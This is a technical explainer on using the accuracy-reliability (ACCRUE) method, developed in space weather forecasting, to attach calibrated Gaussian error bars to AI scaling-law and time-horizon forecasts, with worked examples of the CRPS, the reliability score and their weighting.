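# Putting calibrated error bars on scaling-law and AI capability forecasts with the accuracy-reliability method

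## What a scaling-law forecast predicts and what its error bar must cover

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates an AI model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the total computation used in training. Developers fit these formulas to small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. Other forecasters fit a trend to the capabilities of released models and extend it to future dates. Both approaches usually produce a point forecast, a single number with no statement of uncertainty. The accuracy-reliability method (ACCRUE), which researchers developed for space weather, turns point forecasts into probability distributions by learning from past errors how wide each distribution should be. Nobody appears to have published an application of it to AI scaling trends. Applying it requires first deciding what is being forecast and which errors the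 distribution's width must cover.

### Loss curves and capability trends

The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen: the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each next token (a word or piece of a word). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the usual curve as a power law with a floor:

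L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The loss above L∞ is the excess loss. A sets its scale, and α sets how steeply it falls as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α).

Suppose a model family's loss, in nats, follows L(C) = 1.80 + 0.80·(C/C₀)^(−0.15), where C is compute and C₀ is the compute of the largest pilot run. Pilot runs are the small runs used to fit the curve. The largest pilot reaches a loss of 2.60 nats. A run with 100 times as much compute should reach 1.80 + 0.40 = 2.20 nats, because 100^(−0.15) is almost exactly one half.

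Buyers and regulators care more about what a model can do, so a second kind of forecast predicts a capability, usually from the model's release date. Raw benchmark scores are awkward to forecast because they cannot pass 100%, and most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds in 50% of attempts. Their group, the evaluation organisation METR, timed skilled people on software and research tasks, fitted a curve of success rate against human time for each AI model, and regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date. The horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

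*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a different target, a single capability number per model, fitted to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that rate for three more years and converting the result into a time horizon gave 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### Four sources of error

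An error bar has to cover the forecast error, which is the observed value minus the point forecast made before the observation. Extra pilot runs reduce only part of that error, often the smaller part.

The error bar must cover random variation between training runs. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, will end with different losses. The difference is usually small. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that the loss of a 111-million-parameter model barely changed across five seeds, except at high learning rates, where it sometimes spiked and did not recover. Benchmark accuracy can vary more. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the accuracies of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across seeds, even when only the initial weights changed.

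Time horizons are noisier still. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the effect of which tasks happen to be in the suite at "often a factor of 2 in both directions". Noise this large can account for the whole width of a forecast interval. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If both ranges are treated as Gaussian on a logarithmic scale, which is rough because the second is lopsided, one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.8 for the forecast and 1.9 for the measurement. If the forecast was about the number METR would publish, measurement noise alone would account for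 its entire width, leaving no room for uncertainty about progress itself.

Noise in the pilots also passes into the fitted parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works out how this happens for a straight-line fit on log-log axes. The forecast is a weighted sum of the pilot results, so an error in one pilot moves the forecast by that error times the pilot's weight. The same algebra holds for excess loss if the floor is known. Suppose the made-up family has five pilots, spread evenly on a log scale over two orders of magnitude of compute, each with noise of 1% of its excess loss. At a hundred times C₀, the largest pilot has a weight of 1.4, and the fitted line has a standard error of 1.95%, or 0.008 nats. Four times as many pilots at the same five sizes would halve the standard error to 0.004 nats. The large run will still have its own 1% noise, another 0.004 nats, which more pilots cannot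 reduce.

A common way to get an error bar is the bootstrap, which involves resampling the pilots, refitting the curve each time, and reporting the spread of the forecasts. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that the result is too narrow because it includes the spread of the fit but omits the spread of a new observation around the fit. Having to estimate the floor widens the error bar further, though not always by much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), fits to three separate seeds gave floors that differed by about as much as repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter model did. The check did not cover settings where the best run was further from the floor, where one would expect the estimated floor to vary more.

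The slope is the most important parameter of a capability trend. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from a horizon of 39 minutes to one of a working month (167 hours), about eight doublings or 4.8 years away. Halving the starting horizon would delay the forecast date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Many measurement errors affect all models alike and so cancel out of the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. More tasks would make each point on the trend more precise, but forecasters can't add points by ordering more pilot runs, because new points come only when developers release models.

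Model-form error arises when the fitted curve has the wrong shape, which no choice of parameters can fix. Suppose we remove the noise from the five made-up pilots and fit them with a power law that has no floor. The fit looks good, with no residual (the gap between the curve and a point used to fit it) above 0.025 nats. But at a hundred times C₀, the curve predicts 1.98 nats when the true value is 2.20. This forecast error is about nine times the worst residual and nearly thirty times the standard error worked out above. More pilots over the same range would make the parameter estimates more precise without correcting the curve's shape.

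Real cases look similar. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a power law without a floor underpredicted the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats, and that adding the floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6% in one model series and from 22% to 10% in its companion. The choice of shape matters even with plenty of data. With 221 pilot runs from the Chinchilla study, two reasonable curves missed the losses of larger models by 1.34% and 0.79% on average. Forecasters can expose a wrong shape by running pilots at higher compute or by holding out the largest ones as a test. Adding runs at sizes already covered helps much less.

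A change in the growth rate is the same kind of error for a capability trend. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for the one-month horizon, centred on late 2029. Using only the 2024–2025 models moved half the probability into 2027 and early 2028. Their interval did not account for future changes in the trend or for whether the tasks resemble real work, and they attributed most of their uncertainty to these two factors.

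Finally, pilot runs provide no information about errors from the measure itself, which can change between the forecast and the outcome. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of the models it could still run. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who had extrapolated the old series correctly would have missed the new one. A doubling also means different things at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried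 a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks cannot reliably test the January forecast of 24 hours.

### Scoring a forecast that has a width

A predictive distribution is a probability distribution over a future observation. The simplest is a Gaussian centred on the point forecast, and the forecaster must choose its width, the standard deviation σ. Calibration, or reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the distributions are, regardless of the outcomes.

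Suppose ten loss forecasts had absolute errors of 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.016, 0.019, 0.023, 0.031, 0.036, 0.044 and 0.058 nats. Two forecasters both made these same point forecasts but gave them error bars of different widths.

| Stated interval | Half-width, σ = 0.02 | Outcomes inside | Half-width, σ = 0.03 | Outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.013 | 3 of 10 | 0.020 | 5 of 10 |
| 80% | 0.026 | 6 of 10 | 0.038 | 8 of 10 |
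| 90% | 0.033 | 7 of 10 | 0.049 | 9 of 10 |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of outcomes on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, as those of the forecaster with σ = 0.03 do. The forecaster with σ = 0.02 is sharper but overconfident, so its forecasts fall below the diagonal at every level. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) provides a real point on such a diagram for each of two neural forecasters. It reports intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile of predicted benchmark accuracy, which should have contained 80% of outcomes. They contained 74.6% for one forecaster and 77.6% for the other, so both were slightly overconfident.

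Comparing forecasters calls for a score that takes in accuracy and width together. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares two curves: the forecast's cumulative distribution F, which climbs from 0 to 1, and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value y. Square the gap between them and integrate over all values z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{z ≥ y}]² dz

The term 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 when z is at or above y, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The gap is a difference of probabilities, so it has no unit, and dz has the unit of the forecast quantity. The score is therefore in nats for a loss and in hours for a time horizon.

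If the width is zero, F is a step at the point forecast μ. It differs from the step at y by exactly 1 between μ and y and agrees with it everywhere else, so the integral is |y − μ|, the absolute error. We can therefore compare a bare number and a full distribution on one scale. Suppose the forecast was 2.20 and the loss was 2.25. The bare number scores 0.050 nats. A Gaussian with σ = 0.03 scores 0.034 (for Gaussians the integral has a closed form), and one with σ = 0.30 scores 0.073. If the loss had been exactly 2.20, the bare number would have scored zero and the Gaussian with σ = 0.03 would have scored 0.007.

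The CRPS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the distribution they actually believe. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), a memorandum from the European weather-forecasting centre ECMWF, explains that the score alone doesn't show whether a bad result comes from too much spread, too little spread or a systematic bias. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately.

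Error bars on AI forecasts should be checked separately at each extrapolation distance, which is how far the forecast lies beyond the last data point, in orders of magnitude of compute or in months. They are calibrated if, over many forecasts made at the same distance, the intervals contain the stated share of outcomes. If the check only used the overall share, a forecaster could offer 90% intervals that hold 98% of outcomes one order of magnitude out and 82% three orders out, average 90%, and still be overconfident at the longer distance, where the most money is at stake. The check needs many forecasts because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see seven or fewer of ten independent outcomes land inside 90% intervals about 7% of the time.

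The width of the error bar can change a decision even when the point forecast stays the same. Suppose the run at a hundred times C₀ is worth paying for only if its loss is below 2.25. The point forecast of 2.20 meets that target, but the chance of missing it is 0.6% if σ = 0.02 and 31% if σ = 0.10.

Safety thresholds raise the same problem, with less precise numbers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy as AI progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress was about twice the company's historical rate, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra concludes that the company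 has probably crossed the threshold, but if the true figure is 1.3, it is well short. The public cannot see most of the evidence that might narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). And because "would not be surprised" has no probability attached, no record of outcomes could show whether ranges of that kind are calibrated.

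## How the accuracy-reliability method turns one number into a distribution

ACCRUE uses the point forecast unchanged as the mean of a Gaussian and learns only the standard deviation, as a function of the information available when the forecast was made.

### Origins in space weather

Space weather is the disturbance of near-Earth space by the Sun, and most of the models that agencies use to predict it produce a single number. The standard way to get a distribution from such a model is to run it many times with slightly different inputs, which takes a lot of computation and is often too slow for a real-time forecast. Camporeale (2018) proposed learning the width of the distribution from past errors instead, in *Accuracy-Reliability Cost Function for Empirical Variance Estimation*. Camporeale, Chu and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to two space weather models in *On the generation of probabilistic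 forecasts from deterministic models*, which the journal *Space Weather* published in 2019. Camporeale and Carè (2020) compared the method with alternatives on eight real datasets in *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models*. The published version of that paper, *ACCRUE* (Camporeale and Carè, 2021), introduced the method's current name.

These papers all treat the forecasting model as a black box and don't try to improve it. A developer who can afford only one large training run is in much the same position. The method needs only the forecast errors ε and their corresponding inputs x. For a scaling forecast, x might be the extrapolation distance. The method assumes input-dependent noise, where the errors are independent draws whose spread depends on x.

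### The score for a single forecast

For a Gaussian centred on the point forecast, the CRPS integral has a closed form that depends only on the error and the width:

CRPS(ε, σ) = ε·erf(ε/(√2·σ)) + σ·√(2/π)·exp(−ε²/(2σ²)) − σ/√π

The error function, erf, gives the probability that a Gaussian outcome lands within k standard deviations of the centre as erf(k/√2), which is 0.683 for k = 1. In the earlier example, with an error of 0.05 nats and σ = 0.03, the three terms are 0.0452, 0.0060 and −0.0169, which add up to the score of 0.034 nats.

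For a given error ε, one width σ minimizes the score. The derivative with respect to σ is √(2/π)·exp(−ε²/(2σ²)) − 1/√π, which is zero when σ² = ε²/ln 2, or σ ≈ 1.20|ε|. The more common log score, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, is lowest at σ² = ε². Forecasters can't use either result to set a width directly because they don't know the error in advance, but the rule for weighting the cost function uses the first result.

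Camporeale and Carè preferred the CRPS partly because it stays finite as σ goes to zero and treats overconfidence and underconfidence more evenly than the log score does. For an error of 0.05, narrowing σ from 0.05 to 0.01 worsens the log score by 10.4, while widening it to 0.25 worsens it by only 1.1. The same changes raise the CRPS from 0.030 to 0.044 and 0.062, respectively. A single disastrous forecast therefore cannot dominate the fit. However, the CRPS also penalizes overconfidence less, and overconfidence is probably the more likely fault in a long extrapolation.

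### The reliability score, worked by hand

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so the reliability score (RS) needs all the errors at once. The first step is to standardize each error by its own width:

η = ε/(√2·σ)

If the widths are right, the η values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√2, whose cumulative distribution is Φ(η) = ½(1 + erf(η)). (The papers call this a standard normal distribution. Strictly, that is the distribution of ε/σ, but the formulas are consistent.) Let C(η) be the share of the N standardized errors that lie at or below η, which makes a staircase with N steps. Then

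RS = ∫ [Φ(η) − C(η)]² dη

This has the same form as the CRPS, with a staircase for the whole set in place of the single step for one outcome. RS has no unit, because η has none. With the standardized errors sorted from lowest to highest and numbered i = 1 to N, the integral becomes a sum:

RS = Σ [ (η_i/N)·(erf(η_i) + 1) − (η_i/N²)·(2i − 1) + exp(−η_i²)/(√π·N) ] − ½·√(2/π)

Suppose forecasts A and B were for one order of magnitude more compute than the last pilot run, and C and D were for two. The forecaster proposes a width of 0.02 nats for the shorter distance and 0.04 nats for the longer.

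| i | Forecast | Error ε | Width σ | ε/σ | η | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | −0.040 | 0.04 | −1.0 | −0.707 | 0.07365 |
| 2 | A | −0.010 | 0.02 | −0.5 | −0.354 | 0.13622 |
| 3 | D | +0.020 | 0.04 | +0.5 | +0.354 | 0.13622 |
| 4 | B | +0.020 | 0.02 | +1.0 | +0.707 | 0.07365 |

For C, erf(−0.707) is −0.683, and the three parts of its term are −0.05609, 0.04419 and 0.08555. The four terms add up to 0.4197. Subtracting ½·√(2/π), which is 0.3989, leaves an RS of 0.0208.

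A staircase with four steps cannot match a smooth curve, so RS cannot reach zero here. Its minimum is 0.0148, reached when Φ(η) equals 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 for the four errors. The proposed widths give an RS close to that minimum. Halving all the widths would raise RS to 0.108, and doubling them would raise it to 0.054.

Bias also raises RS, and no choice of widths can fully compensate for it. A width is positive, so dividing an error by it never changes the error's sign. If all the errors are positive, the staircase stays at zero for every negative η, and RS cannot fall below 0.083 however many errors there are. This matters for scaling forecasts because a curve of the wrong shape tends to miss in the same direction every time.

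### Why reliability alone cannot fix the widths

RS depends on the errors and widths only through the sorted list of η values, and many different sets of widths produce the same list. If A's width in the example changes to 0.01, B's to 0.04, C's to 0.08 and D's to 0.02, then A and C swap their ε/σ ratios of −0.5 and −1, and B and D swap theirs. The sorted list stays the same, so RS is still 0.0208. But the new widths make no sense, because A and B are forecasts at the same distance and B's error bar is now four times as wide as A's.

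For this reason, Camporeale calls minimizing RS alone an ill-posed problem. With two negative and two positive errors, a forecaster could reach the minimum of 0.0148 exactly by choosing each width after seeing its error, but would learn nothing about the next forecast.

Adding the CRPS to the objective helps somewhat, since the mean CRPS rises from 0.0140 to 0.0145 nats when the widths are swapped. Requiring σ to be a smooth function of x helps more, because two forecasts with the same inputs must then have the same width, which rules out the rearranged set.

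### The cost function and its weight

The method chooses the widths that minimize a weighted sum of the two scores:

ACCRUE = β·(mean CRPS) + (1 − β)·RS

The original rule for the weight is β = RSmin/(CRPSmin + RSmin), where CRPSmin and RSmin are the lowest values each score could reach if every width could be chosen freely. The rule makes β·CRPSmin equal to (1 − β)·RSmin, so neither term dominates merely because its values are larger. Three details matter when implementing the rule from the published formulas.

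The published constant in CRPSmin is about 1% too low, which hardly affects β. Substituting σ = |ε|/√(ln 2) into the closed form makes its last two terms cancel and leaves |ε|·erf(√(ln 2/2)), or 0.595|ε|, so CRPSmin should be 0.595 times the mean absolute error. Camporeale and Carè, like the earlier papers, give √(ln 4)/2, or 0.589, times the mean error. That number is the size of η at the minimum, so the formula seems to have left out the error function.

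With the absolute value missing, the four errors in the example have a mean of −0.0025, which would make CRPSmin negative and β equal to 1.004. RS would then have a negative weight, and the fit would favour poor calibration. Camporeale and Carè presumably meant the errors' magnitudes, since the CRPS cannot be negative.

The exact value of RSmin goes to zero as the number of errors grows, from 0.0148 for four errors to about 0.00004 for a hundred. With errors of the size in the example, β would fall from 0.52 to 0.003, and the cost would consist almost entirely of RS, the part that cannot determine the widths. In their code, Camporeale and Carè leave out the constant ½·√(2/π), and this keeps RSmin close to 0.4 for any large sample. They mention the omission only in passing, but the rule would not work on large samples without it.

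This calculation gives CRPSmin = 0.0134, RSmin = 0.414 and β = 0.969 for the example. The four sets of widths have the following costs.

| Widths | Mean CRPS (nats) | RS | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 0.0140 | 0.021 | 0.0142 |
| All halved | 0.0154 | 0.108 | 0.0183 |
| All doubled | 0.0177 | 0.054 | 0.0188 |
| Rearranged | 0.0145 | 0.021 | 0.0147 |

RS has a substantial influence even with a weight of 0.969 on the CRPS, because RS varies over a much wider range than the CRPS when the errors are a few hundredths of a nat. When the widths are halved, about two-thirds of the increase in the cost function comes from RS.

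### Why the rule makes the unit irrelevant

The papers justify the rule for β by the different magnitudes of the two scores. It has a further advantage, which a little algebra brings out. Inserting the rule into the cost gives

ACCRUE = [CRPSmin·RSmin/(CRPSmin + RSmin)] · [(mean CRPS)/CRPSmin + RS/RSmin]

The first bracket does not depend on the widths, so minimizing the cost means minimizing the second. Changing the unit of the forecast quantity multiplies every error and every width by some constant c. The mean CRPS and CRPSmin both scale by c, so their ratio stays the same. The η values do not change, and neither do RS and RSmin. The best widths are therefore the old ones converted to the new unit.

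With a fixed β, the mean CRPS still grows by the factor c but nothing offsets it, so the balance between the two terms shifts. Suppose we tune the example's four widths by multiplying them all by the same factor. With β fixed at 0.5, the best factor is 0.995 if the loss is in nats and 0.920 if it is in thousandths of a nat, an 8% difference in the error bars caused only by the choice of unit. The original rule gives 0.952 in both cases.

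For time horizons, this means a forecaster gets the same error bars whether they measure errors in doublings or in orders of magnitude. But switching from hours to the logarithm of hours changes the error bars, because it changes the shape of the distribution as well as its scale.

*Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions* (Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to non-Gaussian shapes. It replaces the rule with a search over nine values of β, from 0.1 to 0.9, for the one with the smallest √(CRPS² + RS²). CRPS has a unit but RS does not, so the widths can depend on the unit again. The original rule seems better for Gaussian error bars on AI forecasts.

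### Fitting the width as a function of the inputs

The early papers represent σ(x) in two ways. One is a polynomial, which can be used when there is a single input. The algorithm starts from a constant, such as the standard deviation of all the errors, then fits a straight line, a quadratic, and so on up to the tenth order. Each fit starts from the previous solution, and the algorithm stops when a higher order barely changes the value of the cost function. Nothing in this scheme keeps the polynomial positive, so the user has to check that.

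With several inputs, a small neural network takes x and returns log σ, so the width σ is always positive. Camporeale and colleagues used two hidden layers of 20 and 5 neurons, and Camporeale and Carè used 50 and 10. Both teams set aside part of the data for validation and stopped training once the validation loss had not fallen for ten iterations in a row. They trained five networks from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss. Because RS is computed from the whole set of errors, every training step has to standardize and sort them again.

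Some of these choices make the results depend on the unit of measurement again. The network in Camporeale's first paper could only return widths between 0 and 1. For one-dimensional data, Camporeale and colleagues also added a fixed penalty on large network weights, and changing the unit changes how strong that penalty is relative to the rest of the loss function. A forecaster can avoid both problems by dividing all errors by their standard deviation before fitting, then multiplying the fitted widths by the same number.

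Once σ(x) is known, a point forecast can be turned into a Gaussian centred on the forecast, with σ(x) as its standard deviation. Multiplying the example's widths by 0.952 gives 0.019 nats at one order of magnitude and 0.038 at two. A new point forecast of 2.20 nats for a run with a hundred times the compute of the largest pilot therefore becomes a Gaussian with mean 2.20 and standard deviation 0.038. It gives a 90% interval of 2.14 to 2.26 and a 9% chance of a loss above 2.25. The example's four errors are far too few to justify these numbers, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

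### Tests on data with a known width

Nobody knows the true σ(x) for real data, so Camporeale and Carè first tested the method on synthetic data. Three of their datasets had one input and 100 points each. In one, the true width rose linearly from 0.5 to 1. In another, it followed a smooth wave between 0.12 and 0.91, and in the hardest, it swung between 0.01 and 1.01. A fourth dataset had five inputs and 10,000 points, and they fitted the network on 3,300 of those points. They ran every test 100 times.

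Averaged over the runs, the fitted widths followed the true ones closely in one dimension, except that the polynomial failed on the hardest dataset. In five dimensions, where 10,000 points are spread very thinly, the predicted widths also mostly agreed with the true ones. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy a forecaster can expect, because individual runs scattered around them and a forecaster with one record of past errors has only one run.

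The gain over a constant width depends on how much the true width varies. Camporeale compared the method with a standard Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting technique that assumes the same noise everywhere. Both used the same fitted mean and were evaluated by log score on 900 new points. On the straight-line dataset, the median score improved from 1.28 to 1.26 with the network and to 1.17 with the polynomial. On the wave dataset, it improved from 1.56 to 0.57 with the network and to 0.44 with the polynomial.

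The Gaussian process was a weak baseline, however. If the mean were exactly right, the best constant width would score about 1.15 on the straight-line dataset and 0.73 on the wave, while the true σ(x) would score 1.11 and 0.32. On the straight-line dataset, where the true width only doubles across the range of inputs, learning how it varies can therefore improve the log score by no more than 0.04. A forecaster should compare any fitted σ(x) with a well-chosen constant width, especially when there are few errors to learn from.

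Camporeale and colleagues also tested what happens when the point forecasts are biased. In 200 runs per dataset, they gave the method a mean that was either 50% too large in magnitude or 0.5 too high. The error bars widened, and the excess was largest where the true noise was smallest. This pattern would follow if the fitted width matched the root-mean-square error. By a rough calculation, a bias of 0.5 would then increase a true width of 0.5 by 41%, to 0.71, but a true width of 1.5 by only 5%, to 1.58. Calibration worsened only moderately on the two easier datasets, but on the hardest one the fitted width became almost constant and the reliability diagram was far off the diagonal.

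Model-form error in a scaling law would have a similar effect. The error bars would widen to cover past misses but stay centred on the wrong value, so outcomes would keep falling on the same side of the forecast. Camporeale and colleagues suggest using the reliability diagram to detect this bias.

### Where researchers have applied it

The method's first real uses were in the 2018 space weather paper, where Camporeale and colleagues put error bars on a neural network that estimates electron density in the plasmasphere, a region of cold plasma around the Earth. The network had 178 inputs, and its developers had built it on about 400,000 observations. The resulting forecasts were close to perfectly calibrated. They widened with distance from the Earth up to about six Earth radii, as did the spread of the actual errors.

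Their other application was to a model of the strength of chorus waves, which scatter particles in the radiation belts. They used 213,937 errors from 2015 and 2016, a period not used to build the model. The largest gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was about 7 percentage points. That figure covers the entire dataset, including the errors used to fit the widths, so it is weak evidence of performance on new data.

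Hu, Camporeale and Swiger (2022), in *Multi-Hour Ahead Dst Index Prediction Using Multi-Fidelity Boosted Neural Networks*, forecast an index of geomagnetic storm strength one to six hours ahead. They used the ACCRUE widths to combine several models, weighting each by 1/σ² so that models with narrower widths counted more. They tested the system on 67 storms, leaving out one at a time and training on the rest. The standardized errors were close to Gaussian on the training and validation data but slightly less so on the storms left out. Hu and colleagues suggest that those storms may have come from a different distribution. People forecasting AI capabilities face a more serious version of this problem, since the next frontier model may differ from every model in the record.

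Outside space weather, Bandy and colleagues applied the non-Gaussian version to temperature forecasts for Denver's airport. They fitted it to 8,783 hourly errors from 2022 and tested it on 4,321 from the first half of 2023. The forecasts were for only one hour ahead, and the 2022 data covered every season.

The smallest of Camporeale and Carè's eight real datasets had 308 points, and the space weather and temperature records had thousands or more. Few AI forecasters have a record of even a hundred comparable errors. None of these studies was designed to test whether a fitted width is still calibrated at inputs far outside the range of the data, which is where it would be used in a scaling forecast.

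## Whether sharpness and calibration really compete

Camporeale and Carè designed ACCRUE to balance accuracy against calibration, which they regard as conflicting goals. If they are right, a forecaster must accept a worse CRPS to get calibrated error bars. But the theory of scoring rules implies that the CRPS already rewards calibration and that the best forecast achieves both goals. Which of these views is right affects what RS is for and how much weight it should get.

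### The argument for a conflict

A single forecast gets its lowest CRPS when its width is σ ≈ 1.20|ε|. If every forecast has that width, every standardized error η is either +0.589 or −0.589, so every outcome falls at about the 20th or the 80th percentile of its forecast. The 50% intervals then contain none of the outcomes, and the 60% intervals contain all of them. If half the errors are positive, RS is 0.056, whereas calibrated forecasts would bring it close to zero in a large sample. No set of widths can therefore minimize both CRPS and RS. The log score has the same problem, because its best width is |ε|, which puts every outcome one standard deviation from the centre.

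Camporeale and Carè illustrated this with 1,000 simulated errors whose true widths they knew. The true widths gave almost perfect calibration. As they gradually moved each width towards |ε|, the average log score improved from 0.45 to 0.07, but the reliability diagram moved further from the diagonal.

They describe calibration as competing with "accuracy (sharpness)", but these are different things. Sharpness ignores the outcomes, while the CRPS depends on them and partly measures calibration. Hersbach showed this in 2000 for ensemble weather forecasts, by splitting the average score into three parts. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, write the split as

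mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always forecasts the overall distribution of outcomes, so it depends only on the outcomes. Discrimination is the improvement in score from telling different situations apart. Miscalibration is the squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, summed over all probability levels, with more weight where the forecasts are more spread out.

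Hersbach's version has flaws. He defined discrimination as whatever was left over, so it can be negative, and Arnold and colleagues give examples of miscalibrated forecasts for which the miscalibration term is zero. They propose a different split without negative parts. But Hersbach's version has a simple form for Gaussian forecasts that all have the same width σ. Substituting them into the general formula gives

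miscalibration = √2·σ·RS

In this case the CRPS already includes RS, so adding RS to the cost function counts calibration twice. The two RS terms differ only by the factor σ, which is important for overconfident forecasts.

### The reply from scoring theory

The CRPS is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the forecast is the true distribution. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) gives this result for all distributions with a finite mean. Since the true distribution is calibrated, a forecaster who minimizes the expected CRPS produces calibrated forecasts.

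Both arguments are mathematically correct, but they differ in what the forecaster knows when choosing the widths. Camporeale and Carè minimize the score for errors that have already been observed, while propriety concerns the expected score before the errors are known.

Suppose all errors come from a Gaussian with a true width of 1. Setting each width to 1.20|ε| after seeing the error ε gives a mean CRPS of 0.475, compared with 0.564 for the true width. If the forecaster then reuses each width for a new forecast under the same conditions, the expected CRPS rises to 0.634, which is 12% worse than with the true width. The 90% intervals, which contained every past outcome, contain only 70% of the new ones. The hindsight widths are therefore worse in both CRPS and coverage on new forecasts, so the conflict exists only for the errors used to set them. The simulation with 1,000 errors has the same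 limitation, because nobody can move a width towards |ε| without knowing ε.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed in 2007 that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and Arnold and colleagues adopt this rule. Calibration comes first because it lets a user take the stated probabilities at face value. It is not enough, since a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by issuing the same historical distribution every time, which doesn't help distinguish one case from another. Under this rule, a forecaster may not give up calibration for sharpness, whereas the weighted sum in ACCRUE allows trading one for the other at a rate set by β.

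A forecaster could follow the 2007 rule more closely by minimizing the CRPS only over widths whose RS is no higher than chance would explain. With the true widths, RS averages about 0.40/N, or 0.013 for 30 errors, and pushing it far below that just fits noise. Camporeale and Carè suggest a similar approach as future work, in which β is chosen to keep RS within limits set by the sample size.

### When no available width is right

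A strictly proper score guarantees calibration only if the true distribution is among the candidates and there are enough data to find it. Suppose the true width is 0.02 nats at one order of magnitude of extrapolation and 0.04 at two, with equal numbers of forecasts at each, but the forecaster must use a single width for both. Expected CRPS is lowest at a width of 0.029 nats, where the 90% intervals contain 88% of outcomes, so minimizing it makes the intervals slightly too narrow even without hindsight. The expected log score is best at 0.032 nats, where the intervals contain 90% of outcomes.

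Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that if the candidate forecasts include the true distribution, adding a penalty for miscalibration doesn't move the optimum, because the penalty is zero there. If they don't include it, an informative but miscalibrated forecast may get the lowest score, and the penalty then improves calibration but makes the score somewhat worse.

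They measured this trade-off on 72-hour-ahead wind forecasts for 124 weather stations. They fitted a simple parametric model by minimizing the CRPS, with and without a penalty on miscalibration, and tested it on 15 later months. The penalty reduced miscalibration by 17.1% and made the CRPS 0.28% worse. A penalty aimed only at wind speeds above 12.5 metres per second reduced miscalibration above that threshold by 65%, but it made the CRPS 4.8% worse and nearly tripled overall miscalibration. In *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) recalibrated only the part of each forecast above a threshold, on eight benchmark datasets, and also found trade-offs with proper scores and overall calibration.

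Sharpness and calibration do compete when the model is wrong, and the size of the trade-off depends on how wrong the model is and where the user wants calibration. The trade-off could be a good deal larger than 0.28% for AI forecasts, because a Gaussian centred on an extrapolated curve is wrong whenever the curve has the wrong shape.

### RS as a guard against overfitting

Camporeale and Carè also suggest reading RS as a regularization term, which is added to the cost function to discourage a model from fitting noise in its training data. Bandy and colleagues repeat both ideas, calling accuracy and reliability competing objectives but also warning that minimizing the CRPS alone could lead to overfitting and minimizing RS alone to underfitting.

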